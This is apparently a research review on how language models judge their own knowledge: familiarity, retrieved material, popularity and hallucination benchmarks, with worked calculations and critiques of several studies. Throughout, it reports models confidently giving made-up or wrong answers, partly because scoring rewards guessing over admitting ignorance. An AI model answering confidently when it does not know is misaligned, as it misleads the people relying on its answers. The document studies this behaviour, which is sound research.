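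Researchers who look for famous subjects with low accuracy and obscure subjects with high accuracy will pick some questions on which the model happened to do unusually badly or well. On new runs, accuracy will move back towards each group's average, and the sets will no longer match. Koriat and Levy-Sadot mention this problem, known as regression to the mean. With models, researchers can easily avoid it by selecting questions using one batch of answers and checking the match on another.

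The measure of accuracy must also match what the model was asked to predict. A human feeling of knowing usually predicts recognition, and *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built a similar test from definitions of 2,406 English and Chinese words. Before trying to name a word, a model rated its chance of picking it out of four options. It then had 21 attempts to name the word and took the four-option test. Models recognised most of the words they never managed to name, so a rating that looks overconfident compared with the naming score may be justified for recognition.

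Xia and colleagues also found that a word's general difficulty, measured as the average failure rate of the other five models on it, predicted a model's failures better than probes on that model's own activations did. This is a reason to match questions on how other models perform too.

Another way to hold correctness constant is to use statements that have no real-world truth value. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) compares statements about fictional entities, which a model has probably seen in training, with statements about synthetic entities designed to be unfamiliar. This separates familiarity from truth but not from the amount retrieved, because a well-known fictional character also leads the model to retrieve a lot of material.

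### Names the model half knows

One simple way to write Koriat and Levy-Sadot's combined model is

$$J = F\,(0.5 + 0.5\,V)$$

where $J$ is confidence, $F$ is the familiarity of the name and $V$ is volume, all between 0 and 1. The equal weights are arbitrary. Familiarity multiplies the whole expression because an unfamiliar name hardly prompts a search.

Familiarity probably grows faster than knowledge. A painter's name may appear in forty documents, only one of which gives her birthplace. Forty mentions may be enough for a model to recognise her, while one mention of her birthplace may be too few for it to learn the fact. The following figures for three invented painters are made up:

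| Painter | Familiarity | Volume | Share of answers correct | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Half-known | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Unknown | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The model is confident and usually right about the famous painter, and it has almost no confidence in its answers about the unknown one. It is most overconfident about the half-known painter, because her name is familiar enough to prompt a search and much of what the search finds is wrong or irrelevant.

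Such a peak would count against the strict self-evaluation view, which predicts little overconfidence for any of the three painters. But it would not single out the combined model, because familiarity alone and volume alone also predict a peak. With the same figures, they give the half-known painter an overconfidence of 0.65 and 0.25 respectively, in each case more than for the other two painters. Only the combined model predicts that volume affects confidence more when the name is familiar. In that model, raising volume by 0.2 adds 0.08 to confidence for the half-known painter but only 0.005 for the unknown one.

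Lindsey and colleagues describe a possible example in their article on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. When asked the same about Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, it named a famous paper he had not written. Some of the "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline.

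Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains such errors as cases where the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person, which would be pure familiarity. However, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model guessed the paper from its knowledge that Karpathy works on deep learning. If so, it also had some relevant material to draw on, which fits the combined model better.

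One example cannot establish a peak. Researchers would need many names that fall between known and unknown. Ferrando and colleagues discarded these names because the model got exactly one fact right about each of them.

### The frequency-only alternative

A sceptic can accept that confidence rises with popularity and still deny that metamemory is involved. Training rewards a model for giving each word roughly the probability it has in similar contexts. Suppose 60 per cent of the sentences about painters' birthplaces in the training text name Paris and 2 per cent name Dijon. If the model has no information about a painter except her profession, its best prediction is 0.6 for Paris and 0.02 for Dijon. "Paris" gets the higher answer probability without any judgement about what is in memory.

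Frequency can produce overconfidence too. If only 40 per cent of all painters come from Paris but writers favour them, the model's 0.6 will be too high on a test that treats all painters equally. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) describes another effect, in which common knowledge crowds out less common knowledge that shares part of its wording. A model may therefore give a popular wrong answer even when the right one was in its training text.

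One way to test the sceptic's explanation is to remove the general frequency of the answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, adjust each answer's probability for how likely it is in that kind of task anyway:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{P(a \mid \text{question})}{P(a \mid \text{general prompt})}$$

If a question about a particular painter raises the probability of Dijon from 0.02 to 0.20 and leaves Paris at 0.6, Dijon scores 10 (0.20/0.02) and Paris scores 1 (0.6/0.6). Holtzman and colleagues developed this method for choosing between options, but researchers could also use it to test whether popular answers still get more confidence after the correction. If they do, the sceptic can reply that those answers also appeared more often alongside this painter, and that the correction does not remove the effect of that pairing.

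Stated confidence is harder to explain by frequency alone, because Kumaran and colleagues found that it depends on much more than answer probability. But people may write "certainly" more often about famous subjects, and a model could learn that habit from its training text.

The accessibility view would explain something that word frequency does not if extra material raised confidence without making the answer's words more frequent. Researchers could test this by training their own model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers a template. It trained models on biographies of 64,000 individuals, then tested them with questions about people who were not in the training data.

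An experimenter could write biographies of two invented people without giving either a birthplace. One biography would repeat a single fact six times, and the other would contain six different facts, none of them evidence of where the person was born. Both names would appear equally often, as would the possible birthplaces. If the model were more confident when naming a birthplace for the person with six facts, volume would be the best remaining explanation. If it were equally confident for both, frequency would be enough to explain the result.

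## Confidence on obscure people, places and works

Language models are less accurate about obscure subjects than about famous ones. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer, and found that models were far more accurate when there were many. Mallen and colleagues (2023) published PopQA, a large set of questions about entities from Wikidata, and found that accuracy was also lower for subjects with fewer Wikipedia page views.

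*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that errors increase steadily as a subject's popularity falls, without a proportional drop in confidence, citing work by Zhang and colleagues. The errors would do little harm if confidence fell at the same rate, because a model would then be unsure of the answers it was likely to get wrong.

Average confidence alone cannot show what confidence is based on, so a more informative test compares known and unknown facts about equally obscure subjects.

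### Accuracy and confidence against popularity

Few studies measure both accuracy and confidence across levels of popularity. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) comes close, using models that recommend items from a catalogue and state their confidence. A mistake in this study is a recommendation that is not in the catalogue.

For Amazon products, the study grouped users by the popularity of their target item, the one the model should ideally have recommended. From the most popular group to the least, the share of recommendations that were in the catalogue fell from 52.1 to 28.2 per cent for Mistral and from 50.0 to 40.0 per cent for Claude, but average confidence hardly changed.

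We can estimate that confidence from the calibration errors for the least popular group, which were 0.588 for Mistral and 0.349 for Claude. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence was about 0.87 for Mistral and 0.75 for Claude. Mistral was then overconfident by about 0.35 on the most popular group and 0.59 on the least popular, and Claude by about 0.25 and 0.35.

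Stated confidence was also nearly useless for finding individual mistakes. Across 48 tests, discarding recommendations below a confidence threshold reduced the share of mistakes by at most 1.65 percentage points, and in 18 of them it increased the share.

These results do not fit the accessibility or familiarity view very well, because both predict at least some fall in confidence as subjects become more obscure. A model that reports about 0.87 for everything may simply default to high numbers. The test is also indirect, because it uses the popularity of the target item rather than that of the item the model named. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* has a similar limitation, because it groups questions by the option the model chose.

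### Known and unknown facts about obscure subjects

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared models' confidence with how famous the subject was and whether the model knew the fact. The study used 200 questions from PopQA, 100 about the subjects with the most page views and 100 about those with the fewest. The eight models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended reasoning.

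The study was mainly about what models do when a document contradicts their knowledge, so every question came with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of another film director. Each model answered each question under three prompts. One showed the model its own earlier answer before the document, another instructed it to rely only on the document, and the third instructed it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The model reasoned step by step, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave a final answer. Jeripity Venkata used answers from an earlier study that used no documents to establish which facts the models knew.

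Across all questions, confidence correlated with fame at .305. This correlation came entirely from the difference between the two groups, as models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects alone, the correlation with page views was −.005. The correlation between confidence and having known the fact was .134, which was statistically reliable but explains only about 2 per cent of the variance.

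To compare this with other results, we can convert the correlation into an approximate AUROC. If $r$ is the correlation, $k$ is the share of facts the model knew and the ratings are roughly normally distributed, then

$$d = \frac{r}{\sqrt{k(1-k)(1-r^2)}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the average ratings in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The AUROC comes to 0.58 if the models knew half the facts and 0.59 if they knew a fifth. Either way, confidence separated known from unknown facts only slightly better than chance.

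The strict self-evaluation view predicts a much clearer separation. The familiarity view predicts none if the subjects are equally familiar, but page views are too rough a proxy to guarantee this. If some of the obscure subjects appeared more often in training, the models may have learned more facts about them, and their names may also be more familiar. The accessibility view allows a small separation if models retrieve more when they have learned the fact, but the study did not measure how much they retrieved.

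Two responses about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, suggest how retrieved material could affect confidence. Claude was asked for his occupation, and the document called him a politician. Claude accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under another. In both responses, it recalled that Seki was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet and taught the guitar, and it rated its confidence at 4. On the accessibility view, the same material should produce the same confidence, whichever answer the model gives.

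This pair was not typical. On obscure subjects, confidence averaged 2.98 when models accepted the document's answer and 4.42 when they gave the correct answer. That difference is hard to interpret because the models rated their confidence after reasoning about which source to believe.

### Differences between the models

Jeripity Venkata reports how confidence correlated with a subject's fame and with whether the model knew the fact, for seven of the eight models. These correlations cover both famous and obscure subjects.

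| Model | Correlation with fame | Correlation with knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | .389 | .396 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .384 | .387 |
| DeepSeek V3 | .291 | .283 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .316 | .245 |
| GPT-4o | .312 | .211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .234 | .132 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended reasoning | .196 | .104 |

Jeripity Venkata concludes that the confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama follows a subject's fame more closely than what the model knows, while Claude's confidence follows both equally. The comparison is rough because fame is measured on a continuous scale and knowledge as a yes or no, which tends to lower the correlation with knowledge. Models also know more about famous subjects, so neither correlation isolates the effect of one variable.

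Claude's ratings also depended heavily on the prompt. When told to use its own knowledge, Claude often accepted the document's wrong answer with high confidence. Across all prompts, its confidence was therefore almost uncorrelated with whether it followed the document (−.022), although six of the other models showed a clear correlation.

### What the contradicting document obscures

The main problem with using this study to test theories of metamemory is that models rated their confidence after seeing a document that contradicted the right answer. A low rating could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it had learned it but the document lowered its confidence. A test of the feeling of knowing should collect ratings before the model sees any such evidence.

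When the prompt told models to rely only on the document, they gave its answer 97.8 per cent of the time, and their ratings measured confidence in the document. The correlation of −.005 appears to include these responses, because its reported p-value of .81 requires at least about 1,800 responses, even allowing for rounding, and the other two prompts produced at most 1,600 on obscure subjects. Including ratings unrelated to memory could have hidden a modest relation between confidence and fame.

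Choosing subjects from the two extremes also leaves out half-known names, for which overconfidence may peak. Page views may vary too little among the 100 least-viewed subjects to affect anything, so the near-zero correlation does not rule out an effect of fame over a wider range. The five-point scale also made small differences harder to detect, since Gemini gave the maximum rating in 91 per cent of its responses. The earlier answers covered only five model families and 87.5 per cent of the data.

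In a cleaner version, researchers would ask each question without a document, collect a rating before the model answers, and include subjects at every level of popularity. They would also run each question several times to establish whether the model reliably knows the fact.

### Names that refer to nothing

Invented names are the lowest point on the popularity scale because no training document describes them. Any definite answer about them is made up, so the appropriate confidence is zero.

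*HalluLens* (2025) describes a way to create names for things that do not exist by swapping words between real names. Combining "snowy owl" and "barn swallow" this way gives "snowy swallow", which does not exist, but also "barn owl", which does, so the researchers check every new name against a database. They also have language models invent names for businesses, events and products, then search the web to make sure none is already in use. Because models often recognise names they invented themselves as fictional, two models produce names and a third combines them.

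These methods make the subject unknown, but not entirely unfamiliar. "Snowy swallow" is made of common words and clearly suggests a bird, so a model has plenty of related material to retrieve. On the accessibility view, a model should invent details more confidently for such a name than for a random string of letters.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on concepts that do not exist. The models made up an answer 33.4 per cent of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly said that it existed only 16.2 per cent of the time when asked whether it did. A model can therefore have information that a name is unfamiliar without using it when the question assumes that the name is real. Familiarity alone cannot explain the difference, although "no" is also an easier reply to a question about existence than to a request for a definition.

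Gemma 3 made up answers in 73.3 per cent of cases and Mistral in 33.9 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and 7.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. But models that declined more questions about invented concepts also tended to decline more about real ones, so some of the difference reflects a general readiness to decline, or bias in Fleming and Lau's sense.

### How often leading models guess

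The most useful figures for the newest models come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It measures how often models give a wrong answer when they could have admitted that they did not know. For the original version, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025, *AA-Omniscience*) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The questions have short, exact answers that only an expert would be likely to know. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer once each, without tools.

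The prompt includes an instruction to be clear if the model does not know an answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

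Let $C$, $P$, $I$ and $A$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Artificial Analysis calculates

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+P+I+A}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{I}{P+I+A}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right. All the questions have answers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

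A rate of 59 per cent does not mean 59 per cent of the answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With any two of the three figures, we can work out the rest, including output-bound accuracy, which we calculate here without partially correct answers.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions (%) | Output-bound accuracy (%) |
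|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | 2 | 96 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | 5 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50 | 17 | 79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | about 57 | 12 | 87 |

We calculated the values marked "about" from rounded scores, and the value for Claude Fable 5.2 could be off by about six points. Claude Fable 5.2 has a much higher hallucination rate than the Google models listed near Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2, so it probably answers between 12 and 20 per cent of all questions wrongly.

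A high hallucination rate does not prove overconfidence either. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, is 70 per cent sure of each answer and gets 70 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate is 100 per cent because it never declines to answer. The benchmark can show how willing models are to answer when they are wrong. It does not record their confidence or sort questions by popularity, so it cannot show whether their confidence falls as subjects become more obscure.

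The rate also depends on the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's at 51 per cent. The company then removed questions that it had made public or that had become too easy, revised ambiguous ones and added new ones. On the revised set, Argon's rate was 4 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's was 50 per cent. The gap between these two models remained wide, but a ten-point difference between other models might disappear after a similar revision.

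### Guessing because it pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of confident errors that does not involve metamemory. They begin with why rare facts are hard to learn. A person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model that has seen it once, or never, has no pattern to rely on. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

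That explains why models make errors on obscure subjects, but not why they answer instead of declining. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how developers and benchmarks score answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even an answer with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores more on average than declining.

Suppose a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and a model has a probability $p$ of being right. Its expected score for answering is $p - \lambda(1-p)$, compared with zero for declining. It should therefore answer when

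$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one point, which Jackson and colleagues use for their net score, it should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure. With a penalty of three points, it should be more than 75 per cent sure. Koriat's scoring of the letter strings discouraged guessing in a similar way.

Under this explanation, two models could be equally confident in every answer and still differ greatly in how often they guess, because training gave them different confidence thresholds for answering. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that a wrong answer is worse than admitting ignorance, but not how much worse, so it doesn't specify a threshold.

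Several results show that how often a model guesses varies independently of how much it knows. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests models on descriptions of real entities, found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.80 per cent of the entities correctly. Llama gave a wrong description for 30.00 per cent of the entities and Gemma for 58.67 per cent. These were 49 per cent of the entities Llama failed to describe correctly and 96 per cent of those Gemma failed to describe correctly.

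Larger models in the original AA-Omniscience test were more accurate, but they did not consistently guess less. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16 per cent and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent, whereas GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. In the current results, the small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8 per cent, close to those of Google's far more capable models.

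### What the gap between models implies

Models with similar knowledge can guess at very different rates. This contradicts the simple version of the accessibility view, in which models guess whenever they retrieve enough material and stop when they retrieve too little. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the guessing rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92 to 51 per cent with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A change in the amount retrieved could hardly have cut guessing so much without affecting accuracy more. A change in how training rewards guessing is a more natural explanation, though none of these results tests it directly.

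Koriat's accessibility theory can accommodate the gap if the amount retrieved determines how confident a model is, while training determines how confident it must be to answer. The theory then still predicts that a model should be most likely to guess on questions for which it retrieves a lot, such as those about subjects it has only partly learned. AA-Omniscience does not report which questions each model declines, so its totals cannot be used to test this prediction.

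The familiarity view also allows for this distinction. Known-entity features influence whether a model declines to answer, and training could make refusal more or less sensitive to them. Brzezinka found that models that recognise names about equally well can differ in whether they ever decline.

On the self-evaluation view, Gemini 4 Argon might guess less because it is better at checking its answers. It might also be more cautious, which should lead it to decline some questions it would have answered correctly. On the older question set, Artificial Analysis found that Argon was 5 points less accurate than Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 13 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. Greater caution could explain these gaps, but so could differences in knowledge.

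Researchers could distinguish caution from better checking by requiring models to give an answer and a confidence rating for every question. If Argon were only more cautious, its AUROC would be similar to that of models that guess more, and many of the answers it normally withholds would be right. If it checked its answers better, its AUROC would be higher and most of the withheld answers would be wrong. Calculating AUROC at each level of popularity would also show whether confidence ratings become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as subjects become more obscure.

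## Confidence in popular wrong answers

A model that does not know where a basketball player was born may say "Chicago" because the city's name appears so often in its training data. If confidence follows the amount retrieved, the model should be more confident in a popular wrong answer like this than in an obscure one. Comparing only wrong answers holds correctness constant, as test 1 requires.

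### What models answer when they are wrong

Ni and colleagues asked six language models for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. The models, now old, were a 2023 version of ChatGPT and five small or medium-sized open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). Confidence here means answer probability.

The table gives ChatGPT's accuracy and the median popularity of its wrong answers, measured by the number of Wikipedia language editions.

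| | Films | Songs | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 94.2 | 71.9 | 35.0 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Popularity of the right answer it missed | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |

The wrong cities ChatGPT gave as answers were much better known than the right ones, and the wrong performers were slightly better known. But the wrong film directors it gave were typically more obscure than the real directors.

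The open models show the same contrast, but more weakly. Their wrong answer was better known than the right one in 48 to 64 per cent of their errors on films and 44 to 60 per cent on songs. A name drawn at random from the list of right answers would be better known about half the time, so these figures suggest little tendency to favour famous names. For birthplaces, the range was 69 to 79 per cent. The models knew least about birthplaces and seem to have fallen back on big cities. ChatGPT gave only about 1,150 different places in its 8,667 wrong answers on birthplaces.

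A stronger link between the wrong answer and the question rarely explains the open models' errors either. In only 5 to 10 per cent of errors about films, the wrong answer appeared alongside the film in more Wikipedia documents than the right answer did. The share was 9 to 16 per cent for songs and 33 to 47 per cent for birthplaces.

### Which wrong answers get more confidence

Ni and colleagues then correlated confidence with three measures of popularity, each time holding the other two constant. The results for wrong answers were:

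| | Documents naming both subject and answer | Fame of the answer | Fame of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, ChatGPT | .499 | −.112 | .060 |
| Films, five open models | .179 to .267 | .186 to .310 | .045 to .053 |
| Songs, ChatGPT | .656 | −.014 | .011 |
| Songs, five open models | .140 to .458 | .012 to .205 | −.008 to .105 |
| Birthplaces, ChatGPT | .040 | −.100 | .161 |
| Birthplaces, two open models | −.102 and −.024 | −.016 and .099 | .158 and .168 |

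On questions about films and songs, all six models were more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia often mentioned it together with the subject. A strict check of correctness would not produce this pattern. Familiarity with the question's terms would not produce it either, since the subject's fame made little difference once the researchers had accounted for the other two measures.

The relationship disappears for birthplaces. Ni and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, saying that so few documents mention a player and a city together that the counts vary too little for a fair test. The subject's fame is the best predictor here, which fits the familiarity view, but the correlation is small.

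Even on films, co-occurrence cannot explain most of the overconfidence. The median number of documents that a wrong director shared with the film was zero for four of the five open models and at most one for the fifth. Yet average confidence in wrong answers about films was 0.78 across the six models. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that wrongly named Mario Camerini as a film's director with little sign of uncertainty, although he and the film never appeared near each other in the training text.

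Some of the errors may also be defensible answers. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it contained the reference answer, but several artists may have recorded the same song. Confidence in another of those artists would be justified, and that artist and the song probably appear together in Wikipedia. ChatGPT made only 436 errors on songs, so a few dozen such cases could have noticeably raised its correlation of .656.

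Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, looked for the pattern in newer models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3. They used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and measured the link between question and answer by how far the Wikipedia articles mentioning each overlap:

$$J = \frac{|A_q \cap A_a|}{|A_q \cup A_a|}$$

Here $A_q$ is the set of articles that mention the names in the question, and $A_a$ is the set of articles that mention the names in the answer. If 30 articles mention a film, 50 mention a director and 20 mention both, the overlap is 20/60, or 0.33. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the average rating rose with the overlap.

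This extends the finding from answer probability to stated confidence. But Wang and colleagues report averages across all the models' responses, and models may also be right more often when the overlap is large. Their results for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, are more telling. As the overlap grew, answer probability, probes and several other measures all became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. At the highest level of overlap, most of them did barely better than chance.

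### A correction that uses popularity

Ni and colleagues also used popularity to correct confidence. They trained a small neural network on half of the answers to predict whether an answer was right from its probability and the three popularity measures, then tested it on the other half. If a model was right on fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the questions, they first dropped some answers so that right and wrong ones were equally common.

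With all three measures, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254 and the calibration error from 0.356 to 0.050. These figures alone do not show that popularity helped, because lowering confidence in every answer would also improve both. The researchers therefore tested corrections that use only answer probability. One of these, isotonic regression, replaces each confidence value with the accuracy observed at about that level, without reversing the order of any two answers.

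| Method | Mean confidence in wrong answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, uncorrected | 0.765 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.305 | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Network with answer probability only | not reported | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Network with answer probability and co-occurrence | 0.265 | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

Almost all of the headline improvement comes from lowering confidence in general. Isotonic regression lowers confidence in wrong answers by 90 per cent as much as the network that uses co-occurrence, and has a smaller calibration error. It assigns the same confidence to right and wrong answers that have the same answer probability, so it lowers confidence in both.

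Popularity helps the network separate right answers from wrong ones. Without it, the network ranks a wrong answer above a right one in 16.0 per cent of pairs. Adding co-occurrence lowers this to 12.3 per cent, which removes nearly a quarter of the ranking mistakes. Most of the improvement is for films and songs. When Ni and colleagues converted confidence into a verdict of "right" or "wrong", adding co-occurrence raised the share of correct verdicts from 81.9 to 89.5 per cent for films, but only from 68.7 to 69.9 per cent for birthplaces.

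Despite its title, the correction in *Popular but Wrong* treats a high co-occurrence count as a reason to trust an answer. Ni and colleagues sorted each open model's answers into four groups by confidence and compared right and wrong answers within each group. For films, the right answers shared an average of 10 to 16 more documents with the subject than the wrong ones did. Answer probability therefore seems to give co-occurrence too little weight. Koriat similarly argued that the amount that comes to mind is usually a good guide to whether a person knows the answer.

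The fame of the answer is much less informative. Within the same confidence groups, right and wrong directors differed by less than four language editions on average, and in no consistent direction. The researchers also had the models estimate all the popularity figures. Using these estimates raised the share of correct verdicts across the three topics from 77.1 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent using figures from Wikipedia and Wikidata. The models' estimates apparently reflect popularity to some extent, but they are much less useful than the actual figures.

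Wikipedia is only a proxy for training data, but researchers can sometimes count occurrences in the training data itself. Min and colleagues used OLMo-2, a family of models whose training text, about four trillion tokens, is public. Their system checks whether the two names in a claim ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in that text. If they don't, it searches for documents and has the model rewrite the sentence. It also searches at the start if the names in the question are rare. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, the smallest model answered 32.7 per cent correctly with this system, 25.3 per cent with the best rival method and 20.1 per cent without any documents.

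Min and colleagues stress that finding two names together doesn't show that an answer connecting them is correct, since they may have a different relationship from the one the question asks about. If the names never occur together, though, the model has no direct basis for connecting them. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) likewise finds that counts of short word sequences in training text are weak predictors of truth on their own, but that combining them with answer probability works better than using answer probability alone.

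### Famous options in multiple-choice questions

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah and colleagues varied the popularity of wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views. They took 12,210 questions from four datasets and had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, ranging from popular to obscure. They then built several multiple-choice versions of every question. The three wrong options were random in one version, all more popular than the right answer in another, and all less popular in a third. The researchers tested 22 open models on all of the questions and a few commercial and reasoning models on a subset from MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require combining facts.

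They conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong options. As evidence, they report that when all the wrong options were popular, one model chose one of them 66 per cent of the time. They also found a correlation of −.89 between correctness and the popularity of the chosen option.

Neither figure shows a preference for popular answers. If every wrong option is more popular than the right one, every error counts as a popular choice. The 66 per cent comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which got 31.1 per cent of the questions right, so popular choices and correct answers together make up nearly all of its answers. For each of the 22 open models on MuSiQue, the two rates add up to between 95 and 97.4 per cent. The rate of popular choices is therefore nearly the same as the error rate.

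The correlation has the same problem. Imagine someone who chooses at random among four options ranked from 1, the least popular, to 4. The right answer is always ranked 1, so this person is right a quarter of the time, and the average rank of their choices is 2.5. The correlation between being right and the rank chosen is then

$$\rho = \frac{0.25 \times 1 - 0.25 \times 2.5}{\sqrt{0.1875 \times 1.25}} \approx -0.77$$

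where 0.1875 and 1.25 are the variances of the two quantities. A strongly negative correlation thus requires no attraction to fame. Falcon-7B, which did barely better than guessing on one dataset with 27.4 per cent correct, had a correlation of −.92 there.

Accuracy is a fairer measure, because attraction to popular options should make models choose the right answer less often.

| Wrong options | Mean of 22 open models, all datasets (%) | Llama-3-8B, MuSiQue (%) | Gemma-2-9B, MuSiQue (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, MuSiQue (%) |
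|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 65.1 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8 | 45.5 | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3 | 44.9 | 31.0 | 67.3 |

The open models did about equally well in all three versions. Abdallah and colleagues point out that a world-famous name may have little to do with the question and so be easy to rule out. If so, the models could still be drawn to famous names, but these results cannot show that they are. On EntityQuestions, the largest of the four datasets, we calculate that accuracy rose from 44.9 per cent with random wrong options to 51.0 per cent with popular ones.

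Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning model o1-mini all did worse with popular wrong options, but their figures are inconsistent. A right answer can never count as a popular choice in this version, so accuracy and the rate of popular choices cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. They add up to 109.2 per cent for Claude, 107.5 for Gemini and 109.3 for o1-mini. At least one figure in each pair must be wrong, so the drop in accuracy is hard to rely on.

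Abdallah and colleagues offer two further arguments that popularity rather than ignorance causes the errors. First, five models chose the right option only 52 per cent of the time on questions they had answered correctly without options. This comparison lacks a baseline, since we don't know how the models would have done on the same questions with random wrong options. Gemma-2-9B scored 33.5 per cent on the questions it could answer without options and 33.6 per cent on all questions, so its difficulty may lie in the multiple-choice format.

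The other argument is that, of the questions models missed when the wrong options were popular, they answered 29 per cent correctly when the wrong options were obscure. But on EntityQuestions, the opposite change was at least as common. Models answered 14.2 per cent of questions correctly only when the wrong options were obscure, and we calculate that they answered 20.6 per cent correctly only when the wrong options were popular.

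A version with "None of the above" as the right answer gives a rough idea of how strongly models favour a famous name. The other options were one famous name and two obscure ones. Models chose "None of the above" 11 per cent of the time and the famous name 34 per cent, compared with the roughly 30 per cent it would have received if they had divided their remaining choices equally among the three names.

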